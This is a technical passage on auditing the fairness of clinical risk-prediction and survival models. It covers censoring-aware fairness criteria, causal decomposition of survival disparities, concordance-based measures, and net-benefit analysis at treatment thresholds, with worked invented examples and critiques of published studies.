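The same model can also have different gaps in different datasets. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) tested the Pooled Cohort Equations and CHARGE-AF, a score for the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). The data came from Explorys (records from many US health systems), Mass General Brigham (records from a New England health system) and UK Biobank (a study of British volunteers).

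With CHARGE-AF, the gaps by race and sex were similar in the two US datasets but smaller in UK Biobank, perhaps partly because UK Biobank recruited only people aged 40 to 69. Among patients in Explorys who later developed atrial fibrillation, the score labelled a smaller share of Black patients than White patients as high risk, and the difference was 17 percentage points at ages 75 to 84. Only 5.4% of the people UK Biobank invited took part, and they had lower rates of atrial fibrillation than the US patients. A developer who tested the score only on these volunteers could have missed most of the gaps.

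The direction of the gap also depended on the score. In Explorys, among patients aged 50 to 59 who later had a heart attack or stroke, the Pooled Cohort Equations labelled a larger share of Black patients than White patients as high risk, a difference of 24 percentage points. CHARGE-AF treats White race as raising risk, while the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted higher risk for Black patients. It would therefore be too broad to conclude that risk scores underserve Black patients.

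The CHARGE-AF gap may not be a fault in the score. If Black patients really develop atrial fibrillation less often, even an accurate score will label fewer of them high risk. But atrial fibrillation can cause no symptoms, so a group that gets fewer electrocardiograms will have fewer recorded cases. The score's weight on White race could partly reflect who gets tested, and these three datasets aren't enough to tell whether it does.

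### Splitting a survival difference into paths

So far, the gaps have been in how well a model predicts. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, asks instead why one group survives longer than another. The method divides patients' characteristics into two sets. Confounders, $z$, such as age, are associated with group membership but are not caused by it. Mediators, $w$, such as the severity of illness, may be consequences of it. The method then calculates the survival of a hypothetical population:

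$$s(a,b,c)=\sum_{z,w}P(Y>t\mid a,z,w)\,P(w\mid b,z)\,P(z\mid c)$$

This population has the confounders of group $c$, the mediators that group $b$ would have with those confounders, and the survival of group $a$ given both. With 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority, the difference in survival at time $t$ splits exactly into three parts:

$$\underbrace{s(1,0,0)-s(0,0,0)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{s(1,1,0)-s(1,0,0)}_{\text{indirect}}+\underbrace{s(1,1,1)-s(1,1,0)}_{\text{spurious}}$$

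In an invented example, majority patients have a 4% risk of dying within 180 days, plus 10 percentage points if they are severely ill and 8 if they are over 65. Minority patients of the same age and severity have a risk one point lower. Half the minority and a fifth of the majority are severely ill, and within each group severe illness is equally common at all ages. A quarter of the minority and half the majority are over 65.

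| Minority patients given | Risk of death | Change in survival |
|---|---|---|
| nothing from the majority | 10% | |
| the majority's risk at each age and severity | 11% | −1 (direct) |
| its severity as well | 8% | +3 (indirect) |
| its ages as well | 10% | −2 (spurious) |

Both groups have a 10% risk of death, so a simple comparison shows no disparity. But more severe illness raises the minority's risk by three percentage points, while its younger age and the direct effect together lower it by the same amount. Repeating the calculation at each time point shows how these contributions change.

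Plečko applied the method to 249,958 patients admitted to 181 Australian intensive care units between January 2023 and July 2024, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. Non-Indigenous patients had a survival advantage that grew for about three weeks and then narrowed, and after 80 days its confidence interval included zero. This small total difference combined larger effects in opposite directions. More severe acute and chronic illness reduced Indigenous patients' survival by almost three percentage points at 50 days, and by more at 180 days, in a cohort where fewer than 10% died. Their younger age at admission increased their survival, as did the direct effect.

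These conclusions depend on the causal diagram. Plečko assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both Indigenous status and the mediators or survival, and that censoring is unrelated to the time of death among patients with the same characteristics. The censoring assumption is plausible because follow-up ended when the researchers extracted the data. The assumption about unmeasured factors is more doubtful, and Plečko names remoteness and genetic variation as possible exceptions.

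Whether an effect is labelled "spurious" or indirect also depends on a judgement about causes. Plečko treats neighbourhood disadvantage as a confounder, so its contribution is "spurious". Someone who sees it as a consequence of how Australia has treated Indigenous people would count it as indirect. The direct effect doesn't measure discrimination by doctors, because it includes everything the mediators leave out. The cohort also contains only people who reached intensive care. If Indigenous people become critically ill at younger ages, their apparent advantage from youth partly reflects worse health before admission.

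Readmission is harder to analyse because patients who die can't be readmitted, and those at risk of death are probably also at risk of readmission. Plečko repeated the analysis assuming a weak, a medium and a strong link between the two risks. Indigenous patients had the greater burden of readmission, but the intervals were too wide to draw firm conclusions about the size of the effects.

A disparity in survival is different from a gap in model performance. If two groups have true risks of 10% and 20% and a model predicts both correctly, there is a disparity but no gap in calibration. In the invented intensive-care example, the groups have equal survival, but a model that uses only age, fitted to the majority, predicts an average risk of 8% in the minority when the true figure is 10%. Adding severity raises the prediction to 11%, which is slightly too high because the minority does better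 at the same age and severity. The direct effect in the Australian data suggests that a model with those predictors but without Indigenous status would also overstate Indigenous patients' risk, but Plečko did not test one.

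## Fairness criteria when some outcomes are never seen

Even when an auditor knows what caused a gap, someone still has to decide whether it is unfair. Most definitions of fairness between groups fall into three families, which Sonabend and colleagues write as statements of statistical independence. In the table, $r$ is predicted risk, $G$ is group and $D$ is a yes-or-no outcome, such as a stroke within ten years. The symbol $\perp$ means "is unrelated to", and $\mid$ means "among patients with the same".

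| Criterion | Formula | Yes-or-no outcome | Event times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | $r\perp G$ | Predictions have the same distribution in every group | Groups have the same predicted survival curves |
| Separation | $r\perp G\mid D$ | Patients with the same outcome get similar predictions in every group | Patients with the same event time get similar predictions in every group |
| Sufficiency | $D\perp G\mid r$ | Patients with the same prediction have the same event rate in every group | Patients with the same prediction have the same observed survival in every group |

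With complete follow-up, an auditor can check all three directly. When patients leave early, some of the checks become harder than others.

### Equal predictions

An auditor checks independence by comparing the groups' predicted survival curves, without using outcomes, so a patient who left after a year counts as much as one who stayed for ten. But the criterion makes little sense if the groups' true risks differ, and censoring hides whether they do. If the true ten-year risk is 15% in one group and 25% in another, a model that predicts 20% on average for both overstates the first group's risk by a third and understates the second's by a fifth. Chen gives the example of predicting death in young and elderly people, where equal predictions would be absurd and equal accuracy is the better goal.

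Independence is more useful when the recorded outcomes can't be trusted. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviews 63 metrics from 42 publications and suggests measures that ignore outcomes when the records may reflect unequal access to care. It says such a measure might have exposed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in a program that predicted costs instead of illness, but the figures from their study suggest otherwise. Black people made up 12% of the patients and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically for extra help, so a check for equal selection would have suggested that the program favoured them.

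To find the bias, an auditor would have to compare selection rates among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This is called conditional statistical parity, and Matos and colleagues recommend it when the conditioning factor is legitimate and means the same thing in each group.

### Equal predictions for patients with the same outcome

Separation requires that patients who have a stroke in year three have the same distribution of predicted risks in every group. If leaving the study is unrelated to predicted risk, an auditor can compare the predicted risks of patients with recorded strokes without weighting them, because every stroke in a group at that time had the same chance of being recorded. But a small group may have only one or two strokes in a given year, and strokes that happen after follow-up ends are not recorded.

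Auditors usually choose a time horizon and compare error rates between groups. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event by that time whom the model flags as high-risk, and the false-positive rate is the same share among patients without the event. "Equal opportunity" means that groups have equal sensitivity, and "equalised odds" means that both rates are equal.

Sensitivity combines early and late events, so it needs a correction for censoring, and a careless correction can give an impossible value. Suppose a clinic flags everyone in the eight-patient cohort with a predicted risk of 0.30 or more. In group B, it flags B3 but not B1 or B2. Censoring weights count B3's event as 1.5, which gives a sensitivity of $1.5/2.5=0.60$. B2 left at year four, so the true sensitivity is 1/2 if B2 stayed well and 1/3 if B2 had the event. The estimate is too high in both cases because the weighting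 uses B3, who was flagged, to partly stand in for B2, who was not.

Computing separate Kaplan–Meier estimates for flagged and unflagged patients avoids this. In B, the one flagged patient has an estimated risk of 1, and the three unflagged patients each have an estimated risk of 1/3. The expected number of events is therefore one among the flagged and one among the unflagged, so sensitivity is 0.50.

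Separation suits a waiting list, where a missed patient loses a place to someone else. It can do harm when a treatment is available to everyone above a risk threshold, as an example below shows.

### Equal outcomes for patients with the same prediction

Sufficiency requires that patients with the same predicted risk have the same actual risk, whatever their group. A model that is calibrated in every group satisfies it, but so can a model that predicts half of everyone's actual risk. An auditor can check sufficiency by comparing the groups' calibration curves, but censoring hides the outcomes of patients who left follow-up. If a small group is divided into tenths by predicted risk, one of the tenths may have nobody still under observation at year ten.

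Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, turned this into a test called fair calibration. They split each group $g$ into tenths by predicted probability and calculate

$$\mathrm{HL}_g=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{n_{ig}\,(\mathrm{KM}_{ig}-\bar p_{ig})^2}{\bar p_{ig}\,(1-\bar p_{ig})}$$

where $n_{ig}$ is the number of patients in the tenth, $\bar p_{ig}$ their mean prediction and $\mathrm{KM}_{ig}$ the Kaplan–Meier estimate. A model passes if no group's statistic is significant at the 5% level. It also passes if a second test finds the errors to be similar across groups, so a model that is equally wrong for everyone counts as fair.

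Like the tests that Gauen and colleagues used, the main test is easier for a small group to pass. Censoring makes it harder to pass. The test's denominator is the variance for patients with complete follow-up, but a Kaplan–Meier estimate varies more when patients leave, so a group that loses many patients can fail by chance even if its predictions are right.

Sufficiency is a suitable criterion when treatment depends on a risk threshold, because it means that a predicted 10% risk has the same meaning for every patient. But it gives false reassurance when the recorded outcome is wrong, as it was in the program that predicted costs.

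### Measures built on the Cox score

In October 2019, Maryland's health department began using an AI system to order its waiting list for extra Medicaid services by predicted time until a person would enter a nursing home. With such lists in mind, Keya, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models*, proposed what they believed were the first fairness definitions for survival models. The definitions use the multiplier that a Cox model applies to the baseline hazard, $m_i=\exp(\beta^\top x_i)$:

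$$F_{\text{individual}}=\sum_{i<j}\max\bigl(0,\,|m_i-m_j|-d(x_i,x_j)\bigr)$$

$$F_{\text{group}}=\max_a|\bar m_a-\bar m|,\qquad F_{\text{intersectional}}=\max_{a,b}|\log\bar m_a-\log\bar m_b|$$

The individual measure adds up the cases in which two patients' multipliers differ by more than the distance $d$ between the patients. The group measure is the largest difference between a group's mean multiplier and the population's. The intersectional measure compares groups defined by several attributes at once. Zero is best for all three.

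Suppose Black women and White men have a mean multiplier of 2, Black men and White women have a mean of 1, and the four groups are equally large. The mean is then 1.5 for each race and each sex, so the group measure is 0 for both attributes, but the intersectional measure is $\log 2=0.69$. Keya and colleagues note that a low intersectional value does, however, guarantee a low value for the broader groups.

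The group and intersectional measures are forms of independence. *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* (2022) points out that none of the three measures uses observed times or event indicators, and Zhang and Weiss object that ignoring censoring could introduce substantial bias. Their objection is only partly fair, because the measures compare predictions, which are not censored. The more serious problem is that the measures cannot distinguish a real difference in risk from an error. In the light-chain data, Keya and colleagues used age over 65 as the protected attribute in a model that predicts death, almost exactly the case Chen calls senseless.

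The group measure also depends on how the developer codes the predictors. If the weight for age is 0.05 per year, counting age from 50 instead of 40 multiplies everyone's $m$ by $e^{-0.5}=0.61$. This lowers the group measure by 39% without changing anyone's predicted risk, because the baseline hazard rises to compensate. The intersectional measure does not change because it uses ratios. Keya and colleagues defined all three measures for linear Cox scores and expect them to extend to Cox-type neural networks. A model whose predicted survival curves can cross has no single multiplier to compare.

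Rahman and Purushotham later replaced the multiplier with predicted survival at a chosen time. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes their individual measure, which compares each censored patient with similar patients whose events came after the censoring time. A model predicts from a patient's features and has no information about who will be censored, so censoring only determines which pairs the measure compares. Matos and colleagues advise against using either set of measures until someone validates it for health care.

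### Concordance fraction and concordance imparity

Zhang and Weiss proposed two measures that do use event times. For each patient in a group, the concordance fraction counts all comparable pairs that include that patient and the share that the model ranks correctly. A pair from the same group therefore counts twice, once for each member:

$$\mathrm{CF}(g)=\frac{2c_{\text{within}}+c_{\text{cross}}}{2n_{\text{within}}+n_{\text{cross}}}$$

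Here $n$ is the number of comparable pairs with at least one member in group $g$, and $c$ is the number of those pairs ranked correctly. Concordance imparity is the largest difference in concordance fraction between any two groups.

In the eight-patient cohort, the model correctly ranks all five pairs within A, three of four within B and nine of eleven between the groups. The concordance fraction is $(10+9)/(10+11)=0.90$ for A and $(6+9)/(8+11)=0.79$ for B, and the imparity is 0.12. The gCI is nearly the same measure but counts each pair once. With two groups, neither measure shows which group the model favours in cross-group pairs. Like Harrell's C-index, the concordance fractions use no censoring weights, so they also depend on how long each group was followed.

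Imparity tends to be larger when there are more groups, even if the model ranks patients equally well within each group. If each fraction has an independent standard error of 0.02, chance alone produces an average imparity of 0.023 with two groups, 0.034 with three and 0.057 with eight. Matos and colleagues consider concordance imparity inadvisable for now because it lacks clinical validation and clear instructions for use.

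### A diabetes model compared with PREVENT

In *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both measures to compare a new model with PREVENT. The new model predicts the three-year risk of heart attack, stroke or heart failure in people with type 2 diabetes. They trained it on 19,036 participants in the All of Us research programme and tested it on 4,759 others. For the comparison, they converted PREVENT's ten-year risks to three-year risks.

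| Test patients and model | Women | Men | Black | Hispanic | White | Imparity, sex | Imparity, race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, new model | 0.813 | 0.808 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 0.813 | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| All, PREVENT | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.559 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| No earlier disease, new model | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.610 | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.006 | 0.065 |
| No earlier disease, PREVENT | 0.568 | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.600 | 0.572 | 0.002 | 0.058 |

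PREVENT is meant for people without earlier cardiovascular disease, and among them it has lower imparity for both sex and race than the model by Yang and colleagues, who conclude that their own model is fairer. Their model, however, ranks patients in its worst-served group more accurately (0.610) than PREVENT ranks those in its best-served group (0.600). A clinic that chose PREVENT for its lower imparity would therefore get less accurate rankings for every group. The published table has no confidence intervals, and the two models' imparities by race differ by less than a point, which is too little to interpret.

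At least some of the PREVENT figures must also be wrong or use a different definition, so the study is weak evidence about PREVENT's fairness. The overall C-index is an average of the groups' concordance fractions, weighted by the denominators above. In the cohort, for example, $(21\times0.905+19\times0.789)/40=0.85$. The new model's overall C-index of 0.812 fits this rule, but PREVENT's is 0.485 even though its fractions for women and men are both above 0.55. The table leaves out patients recorded as neither male nor female, but they are under 3% of the test set, too few to lower the average that far even if PREVENT ranked every one of their pairs wrongly. An index below 0.5 is also worse than random order, whereas PREVENT scored about 0.76 at Kaiser.

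The researchers also ended a patient's follow-up at the diagnosis of a competing disease such as kidney disease. Kidney disease doesn't prevent a heart attack, and it was among the strongest predictors in their model. Patients therefore left the analysis just as their risk became clear, and the analysis would miss a larger share of events in any group with more kidney disease.

### Which patients are similar?

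Individual fairness means that similar patients get similar predictions. Its standard form, from a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, limits the difference between two predictions to a fixed multiple $L$ of the difference between the patients:

$$\hat d\bigl(f(x_i),f(x_j)\bigr)\le L\,d(x_i,x_j)$$

This condition can be checked despite censoring because it does not involve outcomes, but $d$ and $L$ are hard to choose. Someone has to decide how much predicted risk may differ between patients ten years apart in age, and how that age difference compares with a difference in blood pressure. Wang and colleagues point out that a young, obese person and an old, fit one can have similar stroke risks despite very different records. Two equally ill patients can also look different on paper because only one has been tested. If $d$ includes race, the model may treat two otherwise identical patients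 differently, but leaving race out may force it to ignore a real difference in risk.

Zhang, Hernandez-Boussard and Weiss, in *Censored Fairness through Awareness*, avoid choosing $L$ by comparing rankings. For each patient $n$, they list the $k$ patients with the most similar features and the $k$ patients with the most similar predictions. The score is

$$\mathrm{DCF@}k=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{\sum_{j=1}^k s_n(\hat q_j)/\ln(j+1)}{\sum_{j=1}^k s_n(q_j)/\ln(j+1)}$$

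where $q_j$ is the $j$th patient on the list by features, $\hat q_j$ is the $j$th on the list by predictions, and $s_n$ is similarity to patient $n$ in features. Perfect agreement scores 1. Suppose the three other patients in a small dataset have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the model swaps the last two, the score is 0.97. If it reverses the whole list, the score is still 0.79, so a value that looks high can be poor.

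The measure uses event times to adjust the similarity of predictions, based on how often the model ranks each patient correctly in comparable pairs. The published formula is asymmetric. If two patients' hazard multipliers differ by 1 and the model ranks the first correctly in 50 percentage points more pairs, the first patient's similarity to the second is 0.67, but the second's to the first is 0.40. Zhang and colleagues also take the similarity of features as given, although deciding how to measure it is the hardest part. This may be why so few people use such measures. Only two of the 63 metrics that Matos and colleagues found were for individual fairness.

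### Why a correct model has unequal error rates

Take an invented model that gives every patient a ten-year risk of either 10% or 30%, and suppose these risks are correct in both groups. In group A, 75% of patients have the lower risk. In group B, 25% do. The event rates are therefore 15% and 25%. A clinic flags everyone with a 30% risk for treatment, and the table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients in each group without it:

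| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 250 | 750 |
| Events among flagged patients | 75 | 225 |
| Events among other patients | 75 | 25 |
| Event rate among flagged patients | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 21% | 70% |

The model satisfies sufficiency but fails independence and separation. The clinic could equalise both error rates with these predictions by treating only 81% of the patients in B with a 30% risk and also treating 45% of the patients in A with a 10% risk. Sensitivity would then be 73% and the false-positive rate 56% in both groups. But the clinic would turn away 145 people in B while treating 339 people in A whose risk is a third as high.

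Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of this conflict in 2016. For each group, let $p$ be the event rate, $\mu_1$ the mean predicted risk of patients who have the event, and $\mu_0$ that of patients who do not. In a calibrated model, the mean prediction for the group equals its event rate:

$$p=p\,\mu_1+(1-p)\,\mu_0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_1+\mu_0}$$

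If both groups have the same $\mu_1$ and the same $\mu_0$, as separation requires, the formula gives them the same $p$. A model that is calibrated in both groups can therefore satisfy separation only if the event rates are equal. The one exception is a model that predicts 1 for everyone who has the event and 0 for everyone else, which makes the denominator zero. Wang and colleagues' description of this exception as a model that "always predicts true risk" is too loose, because the model in the example also always predicts the true risk but violates separation.

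A similar result holds for error rates at a threshold. If $v$ is the event rate among flagged patients, then

$$\text{false-positive rate}=\text{sensitivity}\times\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and sensitivity but different event rates, their false-positive rates must differ unless the model produces no false positives or detects no events.

Independence also conflicts with the other two criteria. If the groups have the same distribution of predictions and each prediction corresponds to the same risk in every group, their event rates must be equal. When event rates differ, independence and separation can both hold only if the predictions are unrelated to the outcome, which makes the model useless for prediction.

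Censoring can make this conflict appear where there is none. In the large invented population used earlier, both groups had a true ten-year risk of 39.3%, so a model could satisfy all three criteria. Counting people who left as event-free gave apparent event rates of 36.0% in one group and 25.9% in the other, and an auditor who relied on those rates would wrongly conclude that the criteria were incompatible.

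### Five years or ten

Choosing a horizon turns event times into yes-or-no outcomes, but the audit's result can depend on the horizon chosen. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 patients, 500 of them at higher risk. A model predicts everyone's risk correctly at both five and ten years, and a clinic flags the same higher-risk patients at either horizon.

| | A, 5 years | B, 5 years | A, 10 years | B, 10 years |
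|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of flagged patients | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Risk of other patients | 5% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Event rate | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| False-positive rate | 46% | 46% | 40% | 46% |

At five years, the model satisfies all three criteria. At ten years, it is still calibrated but fails separation because B's lower-risk patients have many late events. A developer who wanted a favourable result could report only the five-year figures, and if follow-up were short, nobody could check the ten-year figures.

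The treatment should determine the horizon. Five years may be right for a scan that the clinic will repeat in five years, and ten or more for a drug that patients take for decades. Choosing a horizon makes the criteria possible to calculate, but it resolves the conflict between them only if the groups happen to have equal event rates at that time.

An auditor could instead require separation at every event time, without choosing a horizon. Realistic models leave some uncertainty about when each patient's event will happen, and for any such model, this requirement is compatible with sufficiency only if the groups have the same survival curve.

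### Separation or calibration

Wang and colleagues argue for separation on the grounds that patients with similar needs should have a similar chance of being found. They base this argument on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. They add that a model can be perfectly calibrated even if it ranks patients in a "totally incorrect" order. This is true only of calibration on average. If 30% of patients with a predicted ten-year risk of 30% have the event within ten years, and 10% of those with a predicted risk of 10% do, the model has ranked the two sets of patients correctly by ten-year risk.

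A better argument for checking error rates is that comparing sensitivity between groups can reveal a failure that calibration by group cannot detect. Suppose a hospital records so little about group A that the model can only predict 15% for everyone in it, although a quarter of them have a 30% risk. The prediction is calibrated, but with a treatment threshold of 20%, the hospital identifies none of the patients in A who will have the event and 90% of those in B. The remedy is better data about A, since lowering the threshold for A alone below 15% would mean treating the whole group.

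Neher and Wolfson choose calibration. They note that many criteria are incompatible, so the choice must depend on the clinical use and the kind of disparity. Matos and colleagues call equal calibration desirable in principle, but they want a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking alongside it. They advise against equalised odds, mainly because it is unclear how to combine two error rates into one figure, but accept comparing the rates separately when there is a clinical reason for the threshold. They also doubt that equality should be the goal, and suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group to avoid preferring a model that serves everyone equally badly.

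*KAISEN* (2026) assigns fairness criteria by task. It prioritizes equal rates of missed readmissions for planning hospital discharges, and calibration in each group for predicting death in intensive care. In its tests, the method that calibrated better reduced gaps in error rates less reliably. The data were artificial, so the tests illustrate the conflict between calibration and equal error rates but don't show how large it is in real patients.

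Researchers rarely check whether calibration differs between groups. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review of the field, found 184 papers that compared performance measures such as accuracy or sensitivity between groups, but only nine that considered calibration. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness metric.

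When a drug is available to everyone above the risk threshold, calibration matters more than equal error rates, because equalising error rates can mean treating people at 10% risk ahead of people at 30%. When a resource is scarce, error rates matter too. In both cases, a large difference in sensitivity is a reason to check whether the model is based on worse information about one group.

Equal sensitivity also doesn't guarantee equal benefit. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish young child needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. Its developers replaced race with two other predictors, which significantly narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black children and others. The gap in expected benefit also shrank, from 0.015 to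 0.007 on a scale where the average child scored 0.95, but Anderson and colleagues conclude that it did not improve (p = 0.44).

That conclusion is too firm. The test covered only 112 Black children and 180 others, and the reported standard deviation of the change is about a third of the change, which would normally give a p-value well below 0.05. The researchers also calculated benefit from what insurers and families pay, which includes a procedure's price but not the pain it causes. The study does show how much changing the model can alter individual care while the averages barely move. The new version added a catheter recommendation for 27 Black children and withdrew it for seven. Among the other children, it added the recommendation for eight and withdrew it for 35.

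## Errors and benefit at a treatment threshold

A risk model gives a number, and a doctor then has to decide whether to prescribe. Guidelines usually link the two with a threshold. Suppose that treating someone who would otherwise have the event does an amount of good $B$, and treating someone who would have stayed well does an amount of harm $H$. Treating a patient with risk $p$ is worthwhile if $pB>(1-p)H$. Benefit and harm balance at the threshold $t$, where

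$$\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{H}{B}$$

At a threshold of 5%, treating 19 people unnecessarily does as much harm as treating one person who needed it does good.

The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) uses PREVENT to guide decisions about cholesterol-lowering drugs. According to Khan and Eaton's summary, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the guideline recommends treatment when the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is at least 5%, and a high-intensity statin from 10%. Between 3% and 5%, a statin is reasonable after a discussion with the patient. The 3% figure comes from trials in which the benefit of statins exceeded their potential harm at event rates of 3% or more, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026). The main threshold was 7.5% under the older equations, but PREVENT's predictions are 40% to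 50% lower, so the lower threshold does not necessarily make many more people eligible.

### How miscalibration moves the threshold

If a model's predictions are $k$ times the true risk, a patient reaches a stated threshold of $t$ at a true risk of $t/k$. In the Kaiser study by Au and colleagues, PREVENT's base equation had a predicted-to-observed ratio of 1.39 for Korean members and 0.84 for White members. If those ratios held at every level of risk, the real thresholds would be:

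| Stated threshold | Real threshold at a ratio of 1.39 | Real threshold at a ratio of 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| 7.5% (older guideline) | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

A doctor who follows the 5% rule for everyone would start treating Korean patients at a true risk of 3.6% and White patients at 6.0%.

These figures are only approximate for the current guideline. The Kaiser ratios are for total cardiovascular disease, which includes heart failure, while the guideline's thresholds concern heart attack and stroke. The ratios are also group averages, but a treatment decision depends on calibration near the threshold. One of the invented models in the section on calibration predicted 5% for the half of the group whose true risk was 10%, and 25% for the half whose true risk was 20%. These errors cancelled, so its ratio was 1. With a treatment threshold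 of 7.5%, the first half would go untreated even though their true risk was above the threshold.

### Error rates when some outcomes are missing

Besides sensitivity, an auditor can report specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) and positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the event by the horizon). A patient who dies of something else first counts as not having the event.

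The separate Kaplan–Meier estimates that gave sensitivity in the previous section give all three measures. If the model flags a share $q$ of patients, and the estimated risks are $R_1$ among flagged patients and $R_0$ among the rest, then the positive predictive value is $R_1$ and

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{qR_1}{qR_1+(1-q)R_0},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{(1-q)(1-R_0)}{(1-q)(1-R_0)+q(1-R_1)}$$

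In group A of the eight-patient cohort, a threshold of 0.30 flags A1, A2 and A3. A1 and A2 had events and A3 left follow-up at year eight, so $R_1$ is 2/3. A4 was event-free at year ten, so $R_0$ is 0. Sensitivity is therefore 1, specificity is 0.50 and the positive predictive value is 0.67.

As before, the calculation goes wrong if sicker patients leave sooner, here among either the flagged patients or the rest.

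### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced net benefit in 2006 to combine the two kinds of error in one figure. It counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by the harm that the threshold implies:

$$\mathrm{NB}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The version for censored data replaces the counts with Kaplan–Meier estimates:

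$$\mathrm{NB}=q\left[R_1-(1-R_1)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\right]$$

The formula uses only the flagged patients' outcomes. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and treating everybody is the case $q=1$. A model is useful if its net benefit is higher than both.

The formula also shows how much harm a shifted threshold does. Treating a patient with true risk $p$ adds $(p-t)/(1-t)$ to net benefit, which is close to zero near the threshold. If a 5% rule actually starts treatment at a true risk of 3.6%, the extra patients have a risk of about 4.3%, and treating 1,000 of them loses the equivalent of seven true positives. If it starts treatment at 6.0%, the patients left out have a risk of about 5.5%, and not treating 1,000 of them loses the equivalent of five. Failing to treat 1,000 patients at a risk of 20% would lose 158. A moderate calibration error therefore does limited harm per patient, but many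 patients may have risks in the affected range.

*Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models* (Farahmand, Lopez-Mendez and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations in which patients at higher risk left follow-up sooner. The usual estimates understated net benefit by up to 58%. Estimates weighted by each patient's chance of staying were within 4% of the truth, but the error rose to as much as 23% when the model of who leaves omitted one of the two relevant characteristics. A model could therefore appear less useful in one group because that group's high-risk patients leave follow-up sooner.

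The real example is less persuasive. In a German trial of 686 women with breast cancer, using a risk model was better than treating everyone at thresholds from 16.2% to 17.9% according to the usual estimate, but worse according to the weighted estimate. The weights changed the difference between the two strategies by at most about one true positive per 1,000 women, which is less than one woman in a trial of this size.

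### A correct model with unequal error rates

Net benefit can settle what equal error rates would cost in the previous section's example, where a quarter of group A and three quarters of group B had a ten-year risk of 30% and everyone else had a risk of 10%. With a treatment threshold of 20%, each false positive counts as a quarter of a true positive, and the net benefit per 1,000 patients is:

| Strategy | A | B |
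|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | −62 | 62 |
| Treat patients at 30% risk | 31 | 94 |
| Equalise both error rates | −11 | 76 |

Equalising the error rates makes both groups worse off, and in A the result is worse than treating nobody. The calibrated model's net benefit is 31 higher than that of the best simple strategy in each group, despite the large difference in sensitivity. Its total net benefit is higher in B because B has a higher event rate, so a difference in net benefit between groups does not by itself show that a model is unfair.

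*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument in general form. If a model is calibrated in every group, and treatment does the same good and harm in each, the same threshold maximises net benefit for every group. Moving the threshold to equalise error rates cannot increase that benefit. Training a model to have equal error rates usually has a similar effect to moving the threshold, because it pushes predictions away from the true risks and so changes the true risk at which patients are treated.

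*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) criticises the "strict egalitarianism" of current fairness methods, but also considers how a model changes health inequalities. Its measure, subgroup net benefit, includes the harm that disease does to each group as well as the benefit of treatment. If treatment in the example removes 27.5% of the harm of an event, subgroup net benefit with the calibrated model is −141 per 1,000 for A and −224 for B, a difference of 83. Equalising error rates lowers these values to −153 and −229 but narrows the difference to 76. An auditor who looked only at inequality would therefore prefer to equalise error rates, although doing so leaves both groups worse off.

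### A test on ten-year heart risk

Pfohl and colleagues tested the argument on insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 who had no earlier cardiovascular disease or statin prescription. They trained models to predict a heart attack, stroke or fatal coronary disease within ten years. They then evaluated the models on a quarter of the patients, using the older guideline's thresholds of 7.5% and 20%.

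In their preprint, Pfohl and colleagues ended follow-up when a patient left the insurer, died or started a statin, which left the ten-year outcome unknown for about 82% of patients. They used a neural network to estimate each patient's chance of remaining under observation and weighted the known outcomes accordingly. The estimated risks ranged from 8.3% in Asian patients to 13.6% in Black patients. These figures depend heavily on the weights because so many outcomes are missing. Treating deaths as censoring also makes the estimated risks too high.

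The first experiment compared ordinary training on all patients with three kinds of alternative: training a separate model for each group, penalising performance differences between groups, and giving extra weight to the worst-served group. Ordinary training usually gave the highest AUC in every group. Some alternatives had slightly higher net benefit, but only because they were better calibrated near the threshold. Once the researchers adjusted each model's threshold for its miscalibration, no alternative beat ordinary training in any racial, ethnic or sex group.

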